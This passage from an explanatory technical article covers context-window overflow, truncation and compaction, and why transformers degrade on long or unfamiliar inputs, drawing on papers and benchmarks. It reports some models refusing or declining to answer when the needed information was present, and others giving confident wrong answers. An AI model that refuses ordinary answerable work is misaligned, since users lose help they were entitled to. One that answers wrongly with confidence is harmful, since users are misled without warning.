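# Context overflow and abrupt failure in language-model systems given unfamiliar inputs

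## What a context window is and what happens when it overflows

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what should follow the text it has received. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding agents, in which a model can also run commands and edit files. Developers build and train each model for inputs of a certain length and kind, but what users send doesn't always match. Some inputs are too long for the model to process. Others fit, but differ so much from the training data that the model's past results don't reliably predict how well it will respond. Either problem can make a system fail suddenly, sometimes without an error message.

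### Tokens and what fills the window

Models process text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request, counting input and output together. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text used to train the model.

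The model does not retain a conversation between requests, so the harness sends the earlier conversation again each time. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and manages its history. In a chat, the input includes the operator's standing instructions, all the previous messages and answers, and the new message, with room left for the reply. An agent session also includes definitions of every tool the model may call, project files loaded at the start, and the results of each tool call, which may be whole source files or pages of program output.

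Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic counts those tokens toward the window too, as the model produces them. Its interface then strips old reasoning from later turns, except during an unfinished round of tool use, when the harness has to send the reasoning back with the tool's result.

### Training length, advertised window and effective length

People use "context length" for three different numbers. Training length is the length of the longest sequences on which developers trained a model at a given stage. Long sequences take a lot of computation to process, so developers often train on short ones first and add longer ones late in training, which means a model can have more than one training length. The advertised window is the limit that the maker publishes. It can exceed the training length because developers can extend a trained model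 to longer inputs, though how well this works depends partly on how the model encodes each token's position. Effective context length is the input length up to which a model still meets a given standard on a given task, such as answering 90% of questions about a contract correctly. The same model can have different effective lengths for different tasks or standards.

Most leading models now have advertised windows of about a million tokens, or 600,000 to 800,000 English words by Google's rule. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for all four current Claude models, from Fable 5.2 down to Haiku 5.5, with at most 128,000 tokens of output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, made up of at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a software directory listing, gives the same limits for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For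 Gemini 4 Argon, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give a single limit of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output. xAI's *Grok 4.6 on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) lists a smaller window of 500,000 tokens.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a training length on these model pages. Even the advertised context window depends on where the model runs. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 1 million tokens on its own interface and 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry. In *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the Gemini robotics preview complained that the service rejected inputs above 131,072 tokens, an eighth of the documented limit.

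A model may not be able to use its whole window effectively. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot". Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Google's million-token window. Both statements can be true, because retrieval means finding a particular item in a long text, and a model may manage that at a length where it can no longer, say, reconcile forty clauses that bear on one another. Google's figure supports a long effective length for retrieval but doesn't show how well the model performs other tasks at that length.

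### A session that outgrows its window

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up an old code base and says in the first message that it must ask before deleting any file. This instruction is a side constraint, a rule about how a task may be done. The harness sends the model the standing instructions, the tool definitions and the user's message, which total 20,000 tokens. The model replies with a tool call, such as one to list a directory. The harness runs the call, appends the result and sends the whole conversation again. *How Compaction Works in Pi* (Earendil, 2026), written by the developers of the coding agent Pi, describes the same loop request by request until the history no longer fits in the context window.

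If each round adds 15,000 tokens, this hypothetical session reaches 995,000 tokens at the 65th round and 1,010,000 at the 66th. A system with a window of 1 million tokens is then in context overflow, meaning it has more material than fits, and the harness or the provider must refuse, cut or condense something. GPT-6 Astra has a separate cap on input, so the same session would hit the limit there at the 61st round. Four things can happen next.

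| Outcome | What the model receives | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing | An error |
| Truncation | The conversation without its oldest part | Usually none |
| Sliding window | The most recent stretch, cut afresh as the chat grows | Usually none |
| Compaction | A shorter version of the older history, plus recent messages | No error, and no list of what the shorter version lacks |

By default, OpenAI's API rejects a request that is too long and returns a 400 error, the general HTTP code for a bad request. The user loses time, but the harness can detect that the request failed.

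For models from Claude 4.5 onward, Anthropic's interface accepts a request even if the input plus the longest permitted answer would exceed the context window. If the answer then reaches the limit, generation stops and the response includes a code giving the reason. A harness that ignores this code will pass on the partial answer as though it were complete. For older models, the interface by default rejects such a request with a validation error. This error replaced silent truncation. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation explained that models from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on return it "rather than silently truncating".

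Truncation means dropping part of the input, usually the oldest part, to make the rest fit. OpenAI offers it as a setting, "auto", which removes items from the beginning of the conversation. In the session above, truncation removes the user's first message, including the request to ask before deleting. The agent can keep tidying because it still has its recent tool results, but it no longer has that request. This is a silent failure, meaning that the system continues without producing an error message.

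Two posts on OpenAI's developer forum show how easily a system can lose history without raising an error. In *Responses API*, a developer puzzled by overflow errors switched on automatic truncation and reported that it "seems to have fixed the issue". The setting stopped the errors by discarding history, and the same developer wished for more control over how much history the service loaded. *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior* reports that the setting cut any input above roughly 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, far below the limits of the models in use. The requests still succeeded, so the second developer could only have found the cut by looking at token counts. These are single users' reports, and neither establishes how common the problem is.

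With a sliding window, the same kind of loss happens routinely. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces, including its own claude.ai, can work on a "first in, first out" basis, dropping the oldest text as new text arrives. The user may still see a message that the model no longer receives.

Compaction replaces earlier history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. Pi's harness normally checks whether to compact when a turn ends and the conversation is close to the limit, but it can also compact in the middle of a turn after an overflow error. It leaves about the last 20,000 tokens unchanged, which Earendil puts at roughly 5 to 20 turns. In a separate request, it asks a model to write a structured summary of everything older, covering the goal, progress and key decisions. The session then continues from the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the summary and the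 recent turns. The alternative, Earendil points out, is to start an empty conversation and lose prior decisions and unfinished work.

Compaction designs differ in what they preserve. OpenAI's returns all the user's messages followed by a single compacted item, so the sentence about deleting files would survive in the user's own words. In Pi, once that message is older than the protected stretch, it survives only if the summary includes it. Neither design gives the harness an error when information is lost, because the compaction itself completed normally.

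Operators often have reasons to condense older material well before the window is full. OpenAI, for example, doubles the input price of an entire GPT-6 Astra request once it passes 272,000 tokens. Old material can therefore start to disappear far below the advertised window, at a length the operator chose and the user may not know.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Overflow is a matter of quantity. An out-of-distribution input is one that differs from the training data in length, content or form enough that performance on that data is a poor guide. ("Distribution" here means the range of inputs from some source, together with how often each kind occurs.)

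The simplest kind of unfamiliar input is one longer than the model's training sequences, such as a 60,000-token contract when those sequences ended at 32,000 tokens. The content can also be unfamiliar, as in a maintenance log written in a shorthand that one factory's engineers invented. The form of a conversation can be new even when every sentence in it is ordinary. For example, a user might describe a task piece by piece over forty turns and retract some pieces along the way, while the model was trained mostly on complete requests with a single answer.

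The definition is a matter of degree, and it is awkward to apply because outsiders seldom know what a commercial model's training data contained. They tend to infer unfamiliarity from indirect measures or from bad results. Inferring it from bad results alone is circular, since calling an input out-of-distribution because the model failed on it does not explain the failure.

Distribution shift is a change in the inputs a system receives, either over time or between groups. For example, a support assistant tested on questions about last year's products will start to get questions about this year's. The mix of inputs can also change, with more long conversations or more messages in Portuguese, even though no single message would seem strange.

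Overflow and unfamiliar input can occur separately. A months-long chat about cooking may overflow the context window without containing anything unusual, while ten lines of the factory shorthand fit easily into any window but may still cause the model to fail. The two problems can overlap in long inputs, which can exceed what a model's training prepared it for before they reach the window's limit. Fixes for overflow can also produce unfamiliar input. A truncated conversation may start halfway through a task, with replies to questions that have been removed, and a compacted one has a summary in place of earlier dialogue. Whether such histories are unfamiliar depends on whether the developers trained the model on similar ones.

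With a larger window, fewer requests overflow, but the model may handle some of the longer ones badly. A request of 600,000 tokens would overflow a 200,000-token window, and a service that refuses over-long requests would return an error. The same request fits in a million-token window, but if the model handles that length badly, the user gets a poor answer with no error.

### Abrupt failure

An abrupt failure is a large loss of performance over a small change in the input or its length. Some writers call this "non-linear" failure. The invented scores below show the difference between an abrupt fall and a gradual one for two models. Each score is the share of questions a model answers correctly at a given input length.

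| Input length (tokens) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 200,000 | 80% | 94% |
| 300,000 | 65% | 92% |
| 400,000 | 50% | 38% |
| 500,000 | 35% | 35% |

Model A loses 15 points at every step, while Model B loses three points over the first two steps and then 54 in the next one. If the standard is 90% correct, Model B has a much longer effective context length, since it still passes at 300,000 tokens and Model A already fails at 200,000. But Model B is riskier to run near its limit, because its score at 300,000 is almost no guide to its score at 400,000. A tester who measured only at 100,000 and 500,000 would find the same 60-point fall in both models and could not tell them apart. Whether a model appears to fail suddenly therefore depends on how closely the measurements are spaced.

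Overflow can produce an abrupt failure even in a model whose accuracy declines smoothly. In the coding session, a few hundred extra tokens can push the history over the limit and remove the user's entire first message, so the agent loses the constraint from one request to the next.

A failure can be abrupt, silent, or both. When a system refuses a request, the failure is abrupt but obvious to the user. Model A declines gradually and silently. When truncation removes a side constraint, the loss is both abrupt and silent, and the user may not notice a problem until a file is missing.

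No single kind of evidence about these failures settles the matter. Theory and tests on small models can explain why a failure should occur, but they don't show that it occurs in commercial products. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause in a large model, though usually on artificial tasks, while usage data cover real conversations in which many things vary at once. Reports from deployed products prove that a failure happened but give no rate. Tests of detection software measure whether it can catch trouble in time. Operators' practices are weaker evidence, mainly of what they have found worth guarding against.

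## Why transformers fail beyond their training length

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass information between tokens through an operation called attention. Each layer contains many attention heads, which run in parallel. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token so far, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. Because the weights always add up to 1, a very high score for one token reduces the weights of the others.

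### Positions as angles

Multiplying a query with a key gives the same score wherever the two tokens are, so developers usually add information about position. Most open-weight models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which treats the d numbers in a query or key as d/2 pairs, and each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. At position m, RoPE rotates the arrow for pair i by the angle mθ_i, where θ_i = b^(−2i/d) and b is a constant called the base. Pair 0 turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly.

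Queries and keys rotate by the same rule, so for a query at position m and a key at position n, only the difference between their angles, (m − n)θ_i, affects the score. The score therefore depends on the contents of the two tokens and the distance between them, wherever they are in the document.

Longer inputs contain longer distances between tokens, which produce some angles that did not occur in training. *Resonance RoPE* (Wang, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem using each pair's wavelength, 2π/θ_i, the number of tokens it takes to complete a turn. In Meta's early LLaMA models, which had b = 10,000 and d = 128, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6.3 tokens and the slowest about every 54,400. If a developer trains such a model on sequences of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns by at most 4,096/54,400 of a circle, or 0.47 radians (27 degrees). An input twice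 as long takes it to 0.95 radians, and the model has had no training on the upper half of that range. By the same formula, 18 of the 64 pairs have wavelengths above 4,096 tokens and never complete a turn in training.

A transformer run past its training length can fail even on nearby text. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, give the example of a question at position 3,000 in a model with a training length of 2,048. The model misses evidence at position 0, which is farther back than any distance it was trained on, but it also misses evidence at position 2,900, only 100 tokens back. Their explanation is that an attention score, as a function of distance, is a sum of waves, and training constrains that sum only at the distances it covers. When they fitted such sums to random values between −1 and 1 over the first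 2,048 distances, the curves could exceed 8,000 at longer distances. A single score of that size would take nearly all the attention weight from the relevant token 100 places back. Because the curves were fitted to random values, they show that scores this large are possible, but not how large scores become in a trained model.

### Just past the training length

Researchers often measure this decline in performance with perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 3 means the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among three tokens.

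Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained three models on source code in sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each had 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One used RoPE, and another used ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. The third had no position encoding and could infer order only because each token draws on earlier ones. The team had each model predict up to 200 tokens at the end of a file, and gave it increasing amounts of the preceding text as context. The tokens to predict stayed the same, so extra context should only have helped. For files of 2,750 to 3,000 tokens, perplexity was as follows.

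| Context (tokens) | RoPE | ALiBi | No encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,200 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1,400 | 156 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1,600 | 507 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 1,800 | 675 | 14 | 41 |
| 2,560 | 760 | 150 | 536 |

The RoPE model failed abruptly, with its average loss jumping from 1.2 at 1,200 tokens to 5.1 at 1,400. Perplexity exaggerates the jump because it is the exponential of the loss. The model did far worse with 1,400 tokens of context than with only the last 1,024, so truncation would have improved its predictions. The other two models also deteriorated, but at longer lengths.

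A model can also fail without its perplexity getting worse. In *Fourier Position Embedding*, Hua, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on sequences of 512 tokens and tested them on passkey retrieval, which requires a model to find a five-digit number in a long stretch of meaningless text, with 1,000 trials at each length. With RoPE, accuracy fell to zero at twice the training length and stayed there. With ALiBi, it declined linearly, even though perplexity on ordinary web text didn't get worse. Most words in such text are predictable from the last few sentences, so a model can lose all earlier information with little effect on its perplexity.

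Retrieval accuracy held steady with Hua and colleagues' own method, which stops the rotation of every pair too slow to complete a turn in training. This result fits the view that the slow pairs cause the failure. But the method also mixes several frequencies into the remaining pairs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of stopping the slow ones.

Some failures on longer inputs have nothing to do with position. In their main study, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 107 million parameters on ten tasks, such as adding and sorting numbers, mostly with problems up to length 20, and tested them up to length 40. Most models were near perfect at familiar lengths, and those with RoPE did poorly beyond them. But adding longer numbers is also harder because it takes more steps. Wang and colleagues built a test called PosGen to separate the effect of position from that of difficulty. It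 keeps the next token equally hard to work out at every position, so a drop in accuracy past the training length suggests that the new positions are the cause.

### Position interpolation and its costs

In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed running a model with training length L on inputs of length L′ by multiplying every position by L/L′ before computing the angles. In the worked example, doubling the length to 8,192 means halving every position. The last token then gets the angles of position 4,096, and the slowest pair stays within the 0.47 radians it covered in training. However, neighbouring tokens are now half a position apart, so the fastest pair turns by half a radian between them instead of a whole one, and the model must distinguish positions closer together than any in its training.

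They tested interpolation on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. On a set of books, the original model's perplexity was 7.2 at its training length of 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at 4,096. With interpolation, perplexity at 8,192 tokens was 16.1 before any further training and 6.95 after 1,000 steps of it. The same number of steps was also enough to extend the model to 32,768 tokens. Training on longer sequences without interpolation helped very little. After 10,000 steps, the distance over which the model could retrieve a passkey, by the lenient standard of a 20% success rate, had grown from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

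The extended models got worse at short inputs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the original model scored 76.1%, the version extended to 8,192 tokens scored 73.2%, and the one extended to 32,768 scored 64.7%. Scores on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell much less, from 78.9% to 77.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ may depend on close attention to word order, which interpolation would likely blur.

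Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) reported in *YaRN* that earlier interpolated models could extend their context only about eightfold before their output began to degrade, even with additional training. Their method leaves the fast-rotating pairs of dimensions unchanged so that neighbouring tokens stay distinct, fully compresses the slow pairs, and blends the two treatments for pairs in between. It also sharpens the attention weights slightly.

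The same weights can fail abruptly or gradually, depending on when the software running them sets the stretching factor. If a developer fixes the factor in advance, the model can lose some quality on short inputs and then break abruptly past the new limit. If the software recalculates the factor as the input grows, quality declines gradually.

YaRN also provides good evidence about the causes of failure, because researchers can switch it on without retraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models of 345 million parameters on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. A standard RoPE model found a single hidden item 100% of the time at that length and never at 16,000. With YaRN, the same weights scored 99% at 16,000 tokens, 92% at 32,000 and 44% at 128,000. The model had evidently learned to retrieve, but unfamiliar angles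 prevented it from doing so at longer lengths. Familiar angles were not enough for a harder task, following a chain of variable assignments. YaRN helped much less there, and the score fell from 42% at the training length to 21% at 16,000 tokens and 6% at 32,000.

Developers can also slow all but the fastest pair by raising the base. Llama 3 has a base of 500,000. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that its slowest pair covers only about 0.01 of a turn over 32,768 tokens, while its fastest makes more than 5,200 turns. They describe a trade-off between slow and fast pairs. Slow pairs barely change from one token to the next, so they keep a head's ranking of tokens stable but carry little information about exact position. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, but they can reverse which of two tokens scores higher when only distance changes. Wu and colleagues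 prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison of scores must have one problem or the other beyond some length.

The theorem covers a single head in a single layer, and a full model can divide the work among many heads. But the trade-off does seem to hurt real models. Adjusting only the strength of the fast pairs, with no retraining, raised accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. The largest gain was on one task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

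### Dilution

A second mechanism operates even when every angle is familiar. Suppose that one relevant token has a score Δ higher than n equally irrelevant ones. Under softmax, its weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n).

For Δ = 8, e^Δ is about 2,981, so the relevant token gets a weight of about 0.75 among 1,000 distractors, 0.23 among 10,000 and 0.03 among 100,000. Adding 1% more distractors always lowers the weight by less than 1%, so the weight doesn't suddenly collapse at any length.

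Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every softmax head in a standard transformer must eventually spread its weight in this way, because its scores stay within fixed bounds while the number of tokens grows. The proof doesn't give the length at which a particular model stops working. That length depends on how far apart the model's scores are, which they measured in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap between a head's highest and lowest score averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one, so Δ = 8 is generous for a typical head. With a gap of 5.7, the relevant token gets only half the weight when there are about 300 distractors. But the widest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, and a head with that gap would still give the relevant token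 96% of its weight among 100,000 distractors.

Real distractors also vary in relevance, so length alone is a poor measure of how hard an input is. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that how much a head must sharpen its attention depends on how many competitors score close to the top. In the simple formula, ten near-identical contract clauses that score 1 below the right one take about as much attention weight from the right one as 11,000 tokens that score 8 below it.

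To keep the relevant token's weight constant, its score advantage must grow with the logarithm of n, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives. Some developers therefore multiply all scores by a factor that grows with input length. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed this in a simplified model and found that only a narrow range of factors works. If the factor is too small, the representations of different tokens blur together, and if it is too large, each token attends only to itself. Sparse attention instead leaves most tokens out of the softmax. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces failures of document retrieval at the million-token scale to dilution and tries both remedies.

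Results from small models suggest that removing distractors can help a great deal. In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained four-layer models to copy sequences of up to 50 symbols. With RoPE, accuracy fell from 100% to about 4% on sequences of 50 to 100 symbols and to zero beyond that. Their alternative, which drops irrelevant tokens from the softmax and counts distance only over those that remain, still scored 98% on sequences of 200 to 300. Because it changes how the model handles both distractors and distance, the results don't show how much each change contributed.

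Hu and colleagues come closer to separating the causes. They gave several attention designs the same position encoding, a variant of RoPE without the slow rotations, and measured how far attention spread out as inputs grew. With full attention it spread a lot, and retrieval of a single item fell from 99% at 16,000 tokens to 75% at 32,000 and zero at 128,000. But preventing this spread does not guarantee retrieval. One sparse design kept its attention concentrated, yet its retrieval fell from 89% at the training length to 25% at 32,000 because the part of the model that selects which blocks of text to read had stopped ranking the right block first.

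A gradual loss of weight on the relevant token can still produce a sudden wrong answer. If that token's signal falls just below a competing token's, the most probable answer changes. Accuracy averaged over many questions may still decline gradually, because the change happens at different points for different questions. Finding out whether it does in a larger model requires direct measurement, as in a threshold study of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

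### A case where RoPE holds up

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the collapses above. They trained a single attention head on random sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token just before the last one. With RoPE, accuracy fell only from 100% to 83% at 48 tokens, three times the longest training length. With learned absolute positions, where the model has a separate list of numbers for each position, accuracy fell to about 7% as soon as sequences exceeded 16 tokens. Guessing would have scored 5%. Training never uses the lists for later positions, so they contain nothing useful about the task.

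The RoPE head had learned to attend to the previous token. Because its scores depend only on distance, this rule holds exactly in longer sequences. Singh and colleagues attribute the slow decline in attention weight to dilution, and a smooth curve of the kind described above fits the measured weights well.

But their argument holds only if no newly available distance scores higher than the right one. This was true for a one-step rule at 48 tokens. A language model has to combine distance with content in many heads at once, and if the condition failed in the 1.3-billion-parameter code model, we would expect its perplexity to explode as it did. RoPE's dependence on relative distance helps with longer inputs only if the scores at new distances stay fairly low.

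### Recurrent models and unexplored states

Some recurrent models have neither rotary angles nor a softmax over the whole history. They compress all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size and update it with each new token, so in principle they can run indefinitely. However, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, found that perplexity in several of these models also rises beyond the training length. In one version of Mamba-2 with a training length of 2,048 tokens, the spread of values in the state nearly doubled between tokens 2,048 and 8,192.

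Their "unexplored states" hypothesis is that these models fail because long inputs produce states that training never covered. To test it, they continued training on short sequences but started each one from the final state of a different sequence. After 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training budget, models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens could process 128,000 tokens without the rise in perplexity. The values in the state were still large, which suggests that the models had failed because of the values' unfamiliarity rather than their size.

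More training at short lengths can make the problem worse. In one experiment, a Mamba-2 model began to fail past its training length only after training on more than 7.5 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for its size. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in a sparse-attention model without position encoding. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average score rose from 82% to 89% at the training length but fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000 tokens, so testing only at the training length would have missed the decline.

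### What long-context training has changed

Most of the collapses described so far occurred in models that nobody had prepared for longer inputs. The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers routinely add a stage of long-context training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes extending an open model's context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens using a base of 8 million, YaRN and continued training on long documents. A second stage then restores mathematics, coding and reasoning skills, which can get worse during the first. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports four extension stages for another open model, each using 50 to 63 billion tokens. The base rises from 500,000 to 4 million over the four stages.

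With d = 128, a base of 4 million would give the slowest pair a wavelength of nearly 20 million tokens. Training still never reaches some angles, but these now occur only beyond the longest sequences in the extended training. The content of those sequences also matters. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) argues that the data determine which rotation speeds a model comes to rely on. A model may therefore learn little about connecting distant passages from long sequences that rarely require it. Apertus 1.5 addresses this with synthetic questions about long documents, although most of the text in each stage comes from the ordinary mixture used earlier.

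Some models still work well past their training length without extra training. According to Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-Long*, people mainly extend open-weight models this way, without training them further. They extended three base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. They then averaged each model's scores on retrieval, tracking and question-answering tasks at six input lengths, starting at 4,000 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 73% without an extension method, 78% with YaRN and 87% with their own method, which leaves nearby positions unchanged and compresses distant ones only as much as the current input requires. For the smallest model, YaRN with a fixed factor lowered the average from 61% to 53%. Turning on such an extension to handle a few long documents can therefore make a system worse overall.

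### From small models to commercial ones

Experiments on small models can establish causes because researchers can change one component and hold the rest fixed, which outsiders can't do with Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Some of the reasoning also applies to models of any size. The dilution calculation holds for every attention head that applies softmax to its whole input, so a larger model can avoid dilution only through larger score gaps or a different attention design.

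It is much less clear whether unseen angles affect commercial models inside their advertised windows. If a developer trained a model on sequences as long as its window, no request that fits will produce an unfamiliar distance. If training stopped at a quarter of that length and the rest comes from stretching, many requests will depend on how well the stretching works. A user can't tell which case applies unless the developer publishes the training length.

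Results from small models also don't carry over to larger ones in any simple way. The models without position encoding did best overall on Kazemnejad and colleagues' small tasks, but at 1.3 billion parameters the same design failed past about 1,600 tokens and did worse than ALiBi. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that larger recurrent models needed longer training sequences to generalise, so size doesn't necessarily help. Many of the experiments also measured performance only at each doubling of length, which is too coarse to show how abruptly a model failed. To learn where a commercial model starts to fail on a given task, testers have to measure that model on that task.

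## Controlled tests of long inputs that still fit the window

To measure how input length affects a model, a tester has to lengthen the input and leave everything else unchanged. That is hard because longer inputs usually also bring harder questions, more passages that resemble the right one, and evidence in different places. In OpenAI's GraphWalks test, for example, the model receives a list of links between nodes and has to explore the network outward from one of them. Hong, Troynikov and Huber point out in *Context Rot*, a July 2025 study from the software company Chroma, that a longer input in this test means a bigger network. A bigger network takes more work to search, so a lower score could come from the length, the extra work or both.

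The kind of padding added to an input can affect a model's score even when the padding doesn't change the answer. Hong and colleagues give the example of Latent List, in which a model works through a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding the input with operations that cancel each other out lowers scores more than padding it with print statements.

Earlier tests dealt with parts of this problem. The 2023 "needle in a haystack" test hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. Models often score near 100%, but the question tends to share words with the sentence, so models can find it by matching words. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) varied the position of the evidence and found that models used it worst near the middle of the input. RULER (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added harder tasks, such as tracking variables and answering questions from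 many documents. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on two of RULER's question-answering tasks. As the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on one task and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the other. RULER lengthens these inputs by adding documents, so the declines combine the effects of length and distraction.

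### Finding a sentence in a long text

Hong and colleagues at Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. Chroma makes software for retrieving text, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a few well-chosen passages work better than a very long input, but it also published its code. In the main experiments, they kept a question and its needle fixed and changed the amount of surrounding text, using eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. The Qwen models ran with YaRN, which can itself lower scores, so their results are harder to attribute to length.

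The first test varied how closely the needle resembled the question. For each of two questions, the team wrote eight needles, some close to the question's wording and others only loosely related, and measured the similarity with five embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. On short inputs, the better models did well even with the loosely related needles, so the loose wording was not too hard in itself. As the inputs grew, though, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the close matches. People searching a long document seldom know its exact wording, so the standard needle test probably overstates how well models do in ordinary use. Unlike *Lost in the Middle*, this experiment found no notable effect of the needle's position.

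The second test added distractors. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle gave the answer, which was to write every week. The distractors included a tip from a college professor and the worst advice from the same classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with input length. Competition for attention weight would produce this pattern, although the experiment didn't measure attention. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others.

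Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to answer that they couldn't find the information, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. The score counts both as errors, but only the confident wrong answer is a silent failure. An operator who compares only accuracy could therefore choose the model whose errors are harder to notice.

Two further tests changed the surrounding text. In a collection of essays where writing was a common theme, models found needles about information retrieval more easily than needles about writing. In a collection of technical papers, however, the needle's topic made almost no difference. Hong and colleagues say that two topics are too few to generalise from.

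Shuffling the sentences of the surrounding text had a more consistent effect. All 18 models did better when the text was shuffled, although one would expect an inserted sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. The study offers no tested explanation. The difference can't come from the number of tokens, because both versions contain the same sentences. A test that uses shuffled filler may therefore underestimate how much trouble a model will have with a real document of the same length.

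### Long conversations and copying

For a more realistic test, the team used 306 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered each question once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised scores on both versions, but the models still scored higher with the short one.

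This comparison changes more than length, because with the full history the model has to find the relevant messages before it can use them. It comes closer to measuring how much worse a chat product performs when it sends the whole history. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, though it included both.

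In the last test, the model had to copy a text that repeated one word, except for a single different word, such as "apples" among repetitions of "apple". The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words. The score was based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the copy into the original, adjusted for length. A model with the same chance of a slip at every word would therefore score about equally well on long and short texts. All the models got worse as the texts grew, so the larger number of chances to slip does not fully explain the decline. However, one lapse could still spoil a whole copy, because models often kept repeating the common word until they reached the output limit.

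Some outputs had little to do with the task. Gemini models began to insert words that weren't in the text, typically once it reached about 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B repeatedly wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. GPT-4.1 refused 2.55% of the copying tasks and Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89%. The accuracy scores exclude refusals and other non-attempts, so they slightly understate how often the models failed.

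Thousands of repetitions of "apple" are also unlike almost anything people write, so the copying test may measure how models respond to strange content as well as to length. Its results are weak evidence about how models handle contracts or code of the same length.

### Removing retrieval failure and distraction

These tests don't show whether models fail because they can't find the evidence or because they can't use it. Du and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the evidence at the start and the question at the end. The problems were sums of three variables chosen from a list of 50, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

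To check retrieval, the researchers asked the model in a separate request to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and they counted a single altered character as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly with 30,000 tokens of essays inserted, the same number as without them, but its accuracy on the problems fell from 63% to 39%.

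They then reduced the distraction in three versions of the test. The first replaced the essays with blank space. The second put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. The third masked the padding, so the model's attention skipped it entirely while the question kept its distant position. The table gives the change in Llama's score, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of padding.

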